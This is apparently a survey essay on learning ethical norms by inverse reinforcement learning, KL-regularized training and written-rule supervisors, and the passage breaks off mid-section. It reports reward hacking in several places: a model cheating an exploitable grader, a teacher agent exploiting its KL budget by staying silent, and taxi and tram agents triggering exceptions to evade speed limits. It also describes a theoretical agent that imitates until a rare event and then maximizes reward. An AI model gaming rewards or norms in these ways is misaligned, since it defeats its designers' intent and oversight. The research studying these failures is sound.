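Most IRL methods, including maximum-entropy methods, assume noisy rationality, which treats people's errors as random, but real biases are systematic. Suppose rolling through a stop sign saves a driver 1 point now but loses an expected 2 points ten steps later. A far-sighted driver with a discount factor of 0.99 values that loss at 1.81 points today and stops. A short-sighted driver with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at 0.70 and rolls through.

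A learner that models the driver as far-sighted and rational will infer that the loss is at most 1.11 points, because it treats the driver's impatience as indifference. Given the driver's real discount factor, it would infer only that the loss is below 2.87, which is consistent with the true value of 2.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured the effect of such mistakes in simulation. It tested how well a learner could infer the reward from simulated demonstrators with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner that treated a biased demonstrator as noisily rational, meaning rational apart from random errors, could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias, but not its strength, was often enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality.

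They also found that some biases make a person's behaviour more informative, provided the learner models them correctly. In one driving test, the learner had to identify which of four rewards a driver was pursuing. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic much the same way under all four rewards, so watching them revealed almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged normally otherwise, so watching them provided about half the information needed to identify the reward.

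This is encouraging in principle, but Chan and colleagues had the decisive advantage of knowing the biases and the rewards, because they had programmed both. They explain that they used simulated people because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function.

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that in the worst case it isn't. If actions are continuous, a demonstrator can differ from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses an unnatural demonstrator, whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

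Their second answer is a guarantee that holds under an extra condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here θ* contains the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones; π* is the person's actual policy, and π̃ is the policy the learner expects from a person with that reward. Halving the divergence between the two policies halves the limit on the squared error. The constant *c* comes from the extra condition, strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that once raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive. Hong and colleagues say this condition is natural for many biases but give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

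They also tested the idea on ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the volunteers' flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play therefore made errors, but these shrank steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic.

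This result fits with Armstrong and Mindermann's. A nearly correct model of people can lead to a nearly correct reward, but behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model is nearly correct. In Lunar Lander, the researchers could check the answer because they had placed the landing pad themselves. Nobody can check an inferred penalty for rolling through a stop sign in the same way. (Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify the true reward uniquely, which sets aside much of the ambiguity.)

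*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward. Its own method learns the model from data, but guarantees good results for unfamiliar kinds of behaviour only if it has demonstrations from people who behave in the same way. A wrong model also may not cause any visible failure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward remains well defined under a wrong model, although it may not be the person's own.

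A learner's mistakes about what people could have done are especially dangerous. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't properly evaluate a cheaper product. A robot that doesn't realize this will conclude that the shopper likes the expensive product's flashy packaging. In extreme cases, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Similarly, some of Darley and Batson's students may not have noticed the man's distress, and a learner that assumed they had would infer that they didn't care.

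Other researchers are dropping the assumption that demonstrators are competent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not require any of the demonstrators to be optimal, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for a demonstrator who is still learning. These methods address poor performance more than misconduct like that of the stop-sign drivers, who are good at driving and would not stop even if they were more skilled.

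### Separating the demonstrators

Noothigattu and colleagues expect real demonstrations to come from people with different versions of acceptable behaviour, and they propose using the information about who produced each demonstration. In the stop sign example, their IRL method works from an average, which describes a driver who stops 40% of the time. If the 40 law-abiding drivers always stop and the other 60 never do, none of the 100 drivers behaves like that average.

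Several methods find the groups automatically. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces one of them to Babes and colleagues (2011). Their algorithm alternates between assigning each trajectory to the group whose reward explains it best and recalculating every group's reward from the trajectories assigned to it. For the drivers, this could produce one reward that favours full stops and another that favours saving time. Other versions work out the number of groups from the data. Many of these methods handle only a limited set of discrete states, a restriction that the 2026 work aims to remove.

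Grouping demonstrators requires enough information about each one. A driver recorded once may have stopped on principle or because another car was coming. Repeated observations could distinguish the two, but Wu and Lin's cheap recordings of passers-by would often lack them, and following the same people would be more expensive and more intrusive.

The separation would help most with the clinic. An algorithm could recognize asking and sitting as a consistent custom instead of a deviation from queueing, provided the data included enough people who follow it. It would also reveal that the drivers are divided, but someone would still have to judge which group is right. Yang and colleagues could make that judgement in their crossing game because the game had a score, which let them compare successful encounters with failures.

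Another option is to ask people what they approve of. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses people's judgements about which of two alternatives better reflects a value. Its method learns one shared meaning for each value and identifies several groups that weigh the values differently, on the view that a single average doesn't fully describe a society's values.

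*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this approach to sequences of actions. In its framework, people may sometimes act against their values, but software agents are expected to follow them consistently. The paper also proposes asking people to compare trajectories from the learned policies, so they can correct an agent's behaviour as well as describe their own.

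Many of the drivers who rolled through might still say that a full stop is safer. The agent would then learn from their answers a norm that their driving doesn't show. But people can answer insincerely, and treating answers as more reliable than actions is another normative assumption, though probably a better one for traffic laws.

Even accurate information about every group doesn't determine whose values the agent should follow. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. The law provides an answer at the stop sign, but in the clinic an agent could reasonably follow whichever custom the other patients in the room are using.

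## What can the agent learn about situations that nobody demonstrated?

Ethics shaping learns nothing about a state that nobody visited. The equal probabilities it assigns there normally cross neither threshold, so the task reward alone decides what the agent does. (With many actions the rule misfires. If τ_n is 0.1 and there are more than ten actions, equal probabilities fall below the threshold, and the agent loses reward for preferring any action.)

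A lack of records therefore has the same effect as permission, and shaping can push an agent towards situations that have no records. Suppose the pharmacy robot starts in the yard behind the shop, where no customer has ever been. It can walk round to the entrance, or cross the yard, climb onto the loading dock and take the drug there. Each step has a task reward of −1, and getting home has a reward of 10.

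| Plan | Value from the yard |
|---|---|
| Walk round, steal at the entrance | 6.20 |
| Take the drug from the dock | 4.58 |
| Walk round, queue and pay | 3.12 |

Without shaping, the robot steals at the entrance. If that theft carries a penalty of more than 1.8, the robot steals at the dock instead, where there are no records. A bonus of more than 1.62 for queueing would make it go to the till, but in ethics shaping that bonus shrinks as the robot learns to queue.

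Policy orchestration can do better, because the penalties behind the constraint policy π_C are attached to features, so they also apply in places that no demonstrator entered. However, a feature that never occurred gets no useful weight. If no pedestrian appeared in any recording or simulation, the demonstrators and every candidate policy all have a total of zero for "hit a pedestrian", so the data give inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) no basis for penalizing it.

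The orchestrator may leave the reward policy π_R in control even when π_C would handle a new situation well. In Pac-Man, the orchestrator observes only the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so any other danger would not make it switch to π_C.

The orchestrator does have a measure of its own uncertainty. For a context *c*, the standard deviation of its sampled prediction for policy *k* is

$$v\sqrt{c^{\top}B_k^{-1}c},$$

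which tends to be larger for contexts unlike those in training. But a danger that the context leaves out doesn't affect this number. When the number does rise, Thompson sampling chooses between the two policies more randomly. That is a good way to learn about slot machines and a bad way to handle an emergency.

### How many observations does a rare case need?

If a situation arises once in 10,000 independent observations, the probability that *n* observations all miss it is

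$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/10{,}000}.$$

For 10,000 observations this is about 37%, and for 30,000 it is about 5%.

Learning from a single record is unsafe, though. With four actions, C at 0.95 and τ_n at 0.1, one record leads to penalties for the other three actions. If the only person recorded beside an injured stranger walked past, the agent loses reward for stopping. It takes about 157,000 observations to have a 95% chance of at least ten records.

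An agent also has to cope with many kinds of rare situation. If there are 1,000 kinds, each with a frequency of one in 10,000, then 30,000 independent observations will miss about 50 of them on average. Real recordings miss more, because their frames are not independent. An afternoon of video from one street may contain 30,000 frames but only a few hundred separate encounters.

A designer can estimate part of the gap from the records. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, the probability that the next record comes from an unseen state is roughly the share of records whose state appears only once. If 300 of 10,000 records come from such states, the next record has about a 3% chance of coming from an unseen one. But this estimate applies to human behaviour, and the agent may reach different states.

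### Serious cases are rare for people and less rare for agents

People work to keep serious ethical situations rare by fencing off railway lines, locking up medicines and teaching children not to run into the road. Arnold and colleagues make the related point that norms exist partly so that nobody has to experience every state and action to learn that some are forbidden. The better a norm works, the fewer demonstrations there are of what to do after somebody breaks it, so records of honest customers, for example, never show anyone returning stolen goods.

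Trial and error can't make up for missing demonstrations either, because an agent should not have to stab someone to learn that stabbing is wrong. Arnold and colleagues add that an IRL agent can't control which parts of the state space it sees demonstrated.

The agent's reward can lead it to states that people avoid. A person might end up outside the shop with an unpaid-for drug once in 10,000 visits, but an agent that gains from theft will do so on almost every visit. How often a situation appears in human observations is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters for the agent.

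The same thing happens with rewards that look accurate on ordinary behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that used a "real" reward and a simpler "proxy". The two were very similar for the situations an untrained agent produced. As training on the proxy moved the agent further from its starting policy, the real reward rose and then fell, following a roughly quadratic curve.

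### Why missed norms don't show up in tests

Glazier and colleagues left missed constraints out of their results for MESC-IRL because demonstrations may reveal nothing about places that no reasonable path goes near, such as a group of blocked cells in the upper-left corner of a grid.

This is because the method's update rule compares predicted with demonstrated behaviour. Each straight move in the paper's grids loses 4 points, so a route with a six-move detour through the corner scores 24 points less than the direct one. The model gives the detour a probability of about e⁻²⁴ relative to the direct route, or 1 in 26 billion. The demonstrators never take the detour, so the difference between predicted and demonstrated behaviour is far too small to produce a penalty, whether or not the corner is blocked.

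Glazier and colleagues are right that this is not the learner's fault. But a designer who wants to use the agent still needs to know about the corner, because its next task may be there. The false-positive rate they report can't help with this, since an algorithm that inferred no constraints would score zero, the best possible result. The KL divergence from the demonstrations can't help either, because it covers only the routes that demonstrators took.

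In a simulation, researchers could measure the gap by placing a new goal in the corner and counting violations before giving the agent any new demonstrations. The MESC-IRL transfer test was similar, but both agents received 50 demonstrations on the new grid.

### Norms that depend on the agent's own past

An agent can also face an undemonstrated situation in a familiar place, because the right action can depend on what happened earlier. Arnold and colleagues give an abstract three-state example, which a hospital trolley can illustrate. The trolley takes dirty sheets from a ward through a junction to the laundry, and brings clean ones back the same way. At the junction, it should turn towards the laundry if it came from the ward and towards the ward if it came from the laundry.

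If the state includes only the trolley's position, no policy can follow this norm. IRL can't solve the problem, because for any reward over these states some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal. Such policies fail more than half the time, not half the time as Arnold and colleagues conclude. A trolley that always turns towards the laundry gets its first trip right, then goes back to the laundry every time it returns to the junction. One that always turns towards the ward never delivers any sheets. The best available policy chooses at random with equal probabilities, and it fails half the time.

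The queue of recent records that Wu and Lin propose doesn't help the trolley, which needs a record of where it has just been. At the junction, the queue would hold the latest turns made by other people, about half in each direction. Even if it held only the most recent turn, that turn would be somebody else's and unrelated to what the trolley is carrying.

It would help to add the relevant fact to the state, such as "came from the ward" or "has paid". Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting". It works, but as with the crying babies in Grab a Milk, every yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states that the records have to cover. If the state included the agent's whole history, it would never occur twice, so the agent would always be in a situation that nobody had demonstrated.

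Somebody also has to decide which facts to add, and Arnold and colleagues argue that this decision must come from outside IRL. They suggest learning a finite automaton, a simple machine whose few internal states record how far a sequence has progressed. For the trolley, two states would be enough.

### Penalizing whatever people would be unlikely to do

A stricter remedy is to penalize the agent everywhere for departing from a model of human behaviour, without the thresholds that ethics shaping uses. Developers of language models have often done this. They first train a model to predict human text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original predictions:

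$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the original model, often called the base policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. According to *MONA* (2025), the base policy often comes from what amounts to imitation learning.

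The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits it, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models.

For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}.$$

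This is the human policy multiplied by the agent's Boltzmann policy at temperature β, the combination that Griffith and colleagues used. With a human theft rate of 5%, the pharmacy agent again steals 23% of the time at β = 2, and 62% of the time at β = 1. If the model put the probability of theft at one in a million, the agent would steal only about 31 times in a million at β = 1. The penalty is strong when the model is nearly certain that people wouldn't do something. In a situation nobody demonstrated, we need to ask whether the model is that certain and whether its certainty is justified.

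### When the model of people is too certain

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that common neural-network models of demonstrators are overconfident in states far from the demonstrations. The study used simulated robots that walk or manipulate objects. For each state, the network predicts an average action μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. When the task was to open a door with a robotic hand, σ₀ was small near the demonstrated movements and almost zero everywhere else.

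This matters because the KL divergence between two normal distributions contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where μ_π is the agent's average action. Suppose the agent steers 10 degrees away from the model's prediction. With σ₀ at 5 degrees, the term is 2, and with σ₀ at 0.5 degrees it is 200. So the agent comes under the heaviest pressure to imitate where the model has the least idea what a person would do. Rudner and colleagues showed that this made learning slow and unstable, and that simply setting a minimum for σ₀ was not an adequate fix.

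Their solution was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Agents trained with it did much better. But the penalty fades in unfamiliar states, where the task reward then determines the agent's behaviour. A designer wants this when the demonstrations only help a robot learn to open a door. But if they are meant to stop the robot from hurting someone, it loses that protection in unfamiliar states, as it would with ethics shaping.

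### When the model is properly uncertain

Cohen and colleagues argue that honest uncertainty is itself a problem. Their theoretical predictor considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express. (This is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor.) The argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful predictor has to give some probability to actions that the demonstrators would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.
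2. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can seek out those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, such as "find whatever maximizes this number".
4. A predictor that favours short programs is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

The proof compares pairs of explanations, such as "this driver always stops for pedestrians" and "this driver always stops for pedestrians until it first snows in July, and from then on does whatever maximizes reward". Until it snows in July, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The second is less likely only because its program is longer. If it is 20 bits longer, its weight is lower by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

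An agent that waits for snow in July and then maximizes reward therefore has a KL divergence of at most 20 bits from the predictor, or about 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This divergence arises only once, when the agent switches to maximizing reward. Averaged over 1,000 later actions, it is about 0.014 nats per action, which would look like close imitation to anyone who checked the average per step.

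More data barely helps. It rules out a switch at events that have already happened, but there is always a simplest event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

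A simpler observation in the same paper doesn't depend on this theory. The divergence of an agent from a person can be large even when the divergences of the person from a model and of the agent from that model are both small. Suppose a trusted person never steals, while a model of that person and the agent each steal 1% of the time. The divergence of the person from the model is only 0.01, so the model has learned well. The divergence of the agent from the model is zero, so the agent incurs no penalty. But the divergence of the agent from the person is infinite, because the agent does something the person never does.

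### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model scored the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral also served as the base policy.

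The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty but couldn't find a workable strength. Either the agent ignored it after finding a profitable strategy, or the penalty prevented any learning. They replaced it with a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 10 nats, the agent can always do something the base model would do in about one conversation in 22,000, since e¹⁰ is about 22,026.

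With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a silent conversation has room for many replies. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence, because the conversation so far had been silent. The agent had created an unfamiliar situation in which the penalty hardly applied. With 10 nats, it did the same some of the time.

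GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat one in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat one in 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same 20-nat budget, the share of empty replies rose, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total divergence rather than the average per token.

They also think it implausible that real teachers stay silent in even one conversation in 22,000, so the agent must be further from people than from the model of people. This is a reasonable guess about the training data. Mixtral may accurately predict how often blank lines repeat in web documents and still be a poor model of a teacher, because it is a predictor of documents. Either way, the penalty fails to keep the agent close to a teacher.

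The experiment is weaker evidence for the full theory. A silent teacher is rude but not dangerous, and the paper acknowledges that it didn't test the third step, because high reward isn't what makes silence simple. The researchers also trained few agents: three with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. The experiment does show that an agent can steer a good predictive model into simple behaviour that people rarely exhibit, for a small one-off penalty.

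### Does the penalty still help in practice?

Later experiments suggest that a KL penalty reduces reward hacking but often blocks useful learning too. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on programming problems with a grader it could exploit. Without regularization, the model cheated up to 49.8% of the time. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of its starting level.

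*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a related penalty, which keeps an agent near a known safe policy. When the best policy was far from the safe one, often no penalty strength both stopped the reward hacking and allowed the agent to improve.

Errors in the reward also matter. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) cites *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme mistakes are not vanishingly rare. According to the 2024 paper's title, KL regularization does not solve this problem.

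The penalty is still useful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that agents trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with it than without it. Some alternatives are worse. Cohen and colleagues show that if a designer limits total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes), the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even if the model of people is perfect. With a KL limit, anything to which the model gives zero probability at least stays at zero.

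### Asking a person

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious model of people, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps every explanation of the demonstrators that is still reasonably likely and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two explanations remain at an unfamiliar crossing:

| | Stop | Drive on | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
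| First explanation | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Second explanation | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Cautious model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The cautious probabilities add up to 0.7, and the model requests help from a person the remaining 30% of the time. It requests help more often when the explanations disagree more.

With suitable settings, the model very likely keeps the true explanation. If it does, the cautious model never assigns an action a higher probability than the real person does. An agent that stays close to the cautious model is then at least as close to the person, so an agent with a finite KL budget can never do anything that the demonstrators would never do.

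The probability of asking also falls with experience, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. That condition still allows many questions. If the probability fell as 1/t^0.4, for example, the condition would hold and the agent would ask about 6,600 questions in the first million steps.

The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this model or approximate it well. Cohen and colleagues mention comparing the predictions of a group of models, but they are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible. The guarantee also covers only what the demonstrators never do, so it wouldn't stop an agent from rolling through stop signs like most of the drivers it learned from. The agent also needs someone available to answer its questions, and there is no time to ask when a child runs into the road.

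Ethics shaping could already use a crude version of this. It keeps a separate count for every state, so the agent can tell that it has no records for the yard behind the pharmacy and could ask there instead of following the task reward. This is one advantage of a table over a neural network, which may be overconfident in unfamiliar states. But it works only if the state includes whatever makes the situation new. The state of the trolley at the junction doesn't, so the agent would find plenty of records and wouldn't ask.

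### Collecting data where the agent goes

A designer can run the agent, note which states it reaches, ask people what they would do there, and train it again. This is far more efficient than waiting for people to reach rare situations themselves. If people hold an unpaid-for drug outside the shop once in 10,000 visits but the agent does so once in 20 runs, it takes 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that state, compared with 30,000 human visits for the same chance.

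The retrained agent will encounter new situations, so the designer has to repeat the process. The first runs must also take place in a simulator or under close supervision, because the agent has to get into trouble before anyone can label the situation. Wu and Lin's low-cost records of passers-by are no longer enough, and the new data are what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do. But data from the agent's own mistakes would include recoveries from a bad start, which were missing from the best encounters in Yang and colleagues' crossing game.

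### Defaulting to caution

The simplest remedy is to treat undemonstrated actions as bad until someone shows otherwise. A fixed penalty for entering states without records would keep an agent in states that have them, but it would not help the agent choose between actions once it had left those states. In the yard, walking round to the entrance and crossing to the dock are both undemonstrated, so the robot receives the same penalty for its first step either way. Penalising every step without records would make the dock less attractive, but it would also make any legitimate task in a new building less attractive.

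Caution about the reward can be more selective. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* describes training a reward model not to overestimate unfamiliar responses. Agents trained with that reward did better without a KL penalty than with one. The result comes from language models, where an unfamiliar response is easy to replace with a familiar one of similar quality.

In the physical world, an agent may have no familiar action that is safe. Stopping, for example, is usually cautious on a pavement but dangerous on a motorway. Caution also helps an agent obey prohibitions more than it helps it fulfil duties. A robot that does nothing in unfamiliar situations will not steal from the loading dock, but it will also leave an injured person on the ground if its demonstrators never encountered one.

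## When are demonstrations a better source of norms than written rules?

A written rule can cover a situation that nobody demonstrated. "Don't take goods without paying" applies on the loading dock as well as at the till, even if no customer has been there. A rule can also be stricter than common practice, so a designer can require a full stop at stop signs even if most drivers roll through them. People can read a written rule before the agent starts work, argue about it and change it.

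Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, argue that observing people is not enough to teach an agent a norm that must hold without exception, such as that a shopping robot must never steal. They are right, because an agent cannot tell from demonstrations whether an act is absolutely banned or only carries a large penalty.

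People follow many norms they could not write down, and demonstrations can capture these. For example, a driver leaves more room for a wobbling cyclist than for a steady one, but few drivers could give the distance in metres. Demonstrations also mean that the designer does not have to think of every norm in advance. How much work this saves depends on how hard it is to make a written rule usable.

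### Filtering actions with written rules

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, added a "normative supervisor" to a Pac-Man agent that had learned to play for points. Before each move:

1. The supervisor lists the relevant facts, such as where the ghosts are and whether they are scared.
2. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, works out which moves are forbidden.
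3. The agent takes the move it values most among those that remain.

The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, which expresses obligations, permissions and prohibitions ("deontic") and lets exceptions override rules ("defeasible"). It can also express what an agent must do after breaking a rule, which demonstrations of good behaviour rarely show.

Even the rule "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts" needed extra definitions. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is one step from the cell to the north. Demonstrations don't remove all of this work, since Noothigattu and colleagues also had to supply "ghosts eaten" as a feature.

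If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor picks a "lesser evil" by subtracting the number of rules a move defeats from the number it applies. This gives every rule the same weight, so one serious violation can look better than two trivial ones.

The table shows how the agent did over 1,000 games under each set of rules.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
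| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Don't eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Don't eat ghosts or capsules | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Don't eat ghosts or enter the areas around capsules | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The agent with the single rule did about as well as the constraint policy that Noothigattu and colleagues had learned from demonstrations, which averaged 1,269 points and 0.03 ghosts eaten. For a norm this simple, it made little difference to behaviour whether the norm came from a written rule or from demonstrations.

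The written rule did make more analysis possible. Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man has no permitted move only when it is between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with one blocking the way out. The supervisor also logs the positions and available moves for each forced violation, which is more informative than an orchestrator's record of which policy was acting.

But following a rule doesn't always achieve its purpose. In an early test that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man and that ghost moved onto a capsule at the same moment. No rule had forbidden the move, but the capsule made the ghost scared and Pac-Man ate it.

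The supervisor lets a designer change the rules without retraining the agent, but the agent may then play badly because it has not learned to plan around the new rules. Under a ban on eating capsules, Pac-Man could still have won, since it only has to eat the dots. But when the supervisor stopped it from moving through a capsule, the agent sometimes chose to stand still instead, and it could stay there until a ghost caught it. The ban also created more places where ghosts could trap it.

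### Putting written norms into the reward

An agent that trains with the norms can learn to plan around them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write a moral value as a set of norms plus a score for how praiseworthy each action is. They then turn both into rewards:

$$R = R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E).$$

R_0 is the task reward. R_N subtracts 1 for every norm an action violates, and R_E adds at most 1 for a praiseworthy action. The weight w_e sets how much the ethical part counts.

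In this approach, a policy is ethical if it never violates a norm and collects as much praise as possible. If at least one such policy exists, any policy that maximises the sum of R_N and R_E is guaranteed to be ethical. This is because the total of R_N can't exceed zero and the total of R_E can't exceed its maximum, so if some policy reaches both limits, only policies that reach both can have the highest sum.

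The remaining problem is to find a w_e large enough that the best policy for the combined reward is the ethical policy that does the task best. In the pharmacy, any weight above 3.42, stealing's advantage over queueing, would work. Unlike the penalty in ethics shaping, this weight doesn't shrink as the agent improves. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues provide an algorithm that builds the combined reward, so the designer doesn't have to find the weight by trial and error.

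The condition fails in a dilemma, where every policy violates at least one norm. The ethical part of the reward may then be higher for a policy that breaks one norm (−1) to do two good deeds (+1 each).

The definition also makes optional good deeds compulsory. In the researchers' example, an agent finds litter on its way to work. It must not throw the litter at anyone, and it earns praise for putting the litter in a bin. Because an ethical policy has to earn all the available praise, an agent that kept finding litter would have to bin every piece, no matter how late this made it for work.

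### Ranking norms that conflict

Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan deal with dilemmas by ranking the norms, a method they describe in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). The method, called ordered normative restraining bolts, builds on an earlier technique named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*.

The original restraining bolt gave an agent extra reward whenever it satisfied a rule written in temporal logic. This causes problems with conditional rules. "If pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is logically true whenever the crossing is empty, so an agent can collect the reward by delaying on a quiet road. The researchers had shown that in some tasks, however the rewards are set, the agent either ignores the norms or delays in this way, so they switched to punishing violations.

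The ordered version treats each norm as a separate objective and calculates how large each punishment must be to respect the ranking. An agent that learns optimal behaviour provably violates the norms as little as possible, giving priority to the highest-ranked ones. The proof doesn't cover an agent that stops learning before that point.

In one test, an agent had to reach a market by a deadline and stay out of dangerous areas, with the deadline ranked higher. It entered a dangerous area once because there was no other way to the market, but it did not enter another, even though doing so would have let it collect more resources.

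### Agents that bring about their own exceptions

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) concentrates on exceptions to norms. Its system, π-NoCCHIO, contains a model of each stakeholder, and these models generate arguments for and against applying a norm. For a self-driving taxi, the taxi company might argue that the speed limit shouldn't apply when a customer is late, and the police might reply that there are no exceptions in cities.

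The system accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments those attack, and repeats. In a city, the police's argument defeats the company's, so the limit applies. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties can be used to choose between them.

The agent learns two Q-values for each action, one for reward and one for expected violations. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the most reward. Suppose driving at 70 km/h is worth 80 points but breaks the speed limit, while 50 km/h is worth 60 and 30 km/h is worth 40. The taxi drives at 50, however large the reward for speeding. Alcaraz also tested a version that tolerates a set amount of violation, and that taxi took a shortcut across a pavement.

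In a grid of 100 cells, the strict agent scored 77 points out of a possible 79 without breaking any of its three norms. Even this small world needed ten definitions, such as which times count as evening.

In a second version of the task, the taxi lost no points for time spent without a passenger. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and the speed limit did not apply to late taxis. The agent learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger so that it could drive fast. It earned the maximum reward with no recorded violations, and its only gain from speeding was half a point per step.

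Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent obeys the wording of a norm but defeats its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception. People do this too. For example, dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which Alcaraz attributes partly to people wanting a permitted reason to go outside.

Neufeld and colleagues may have seen something similar in Pac-Man. They allowed the agent to eat any ghost once it had broken the rule against eating them, and it broke the rule in 55 of 1,000 games. Without this exception, it had eaten only 43 ghosts in total. Chance could easily produce a gap this large, but they suspect that the extra rewards taught the agent to get into positions where it had to eat a ghost.

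To prevent norm avoidance, Alcaraz has the agent track whether its own actions made an exception more likely. The agent first minimizes violations, then minimizes its use of exceptions it helped to create, and only then maximizes reward. He tried this on six small test cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it can avoid the norm by waiting at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeding.

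An agent that only maximized reward behaved as intended in one of six cases. The basic fix succeeded in four, and the most elaborate version succeeded in all six, but that version also needs the designer to label the agent's goals. The fix's own definition determined which behaviour counted as correct, so the result shows that the fix does what that definition requires.

Alcaraz expects agents that learn from demonstrations to be less prone to norm avoidance, as long as the demonstrators don't avoid norms themselves. The argument is strongest for methods that compare the agent's actions with people's. If taxi drivers don't sit waiting for evening, ethics shaping can penalize an agent that does. But an agent that learns only a penalty for "speeding when not late" could still make itself late on purpose.

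### One speed limit, two sources

Suppose a car must keep to the speed limit unless it is carrying someone who urgently needs a hospital, and the city later removes this exception near schools. None of the researchers tested this case, so the table is based on how the methods work.

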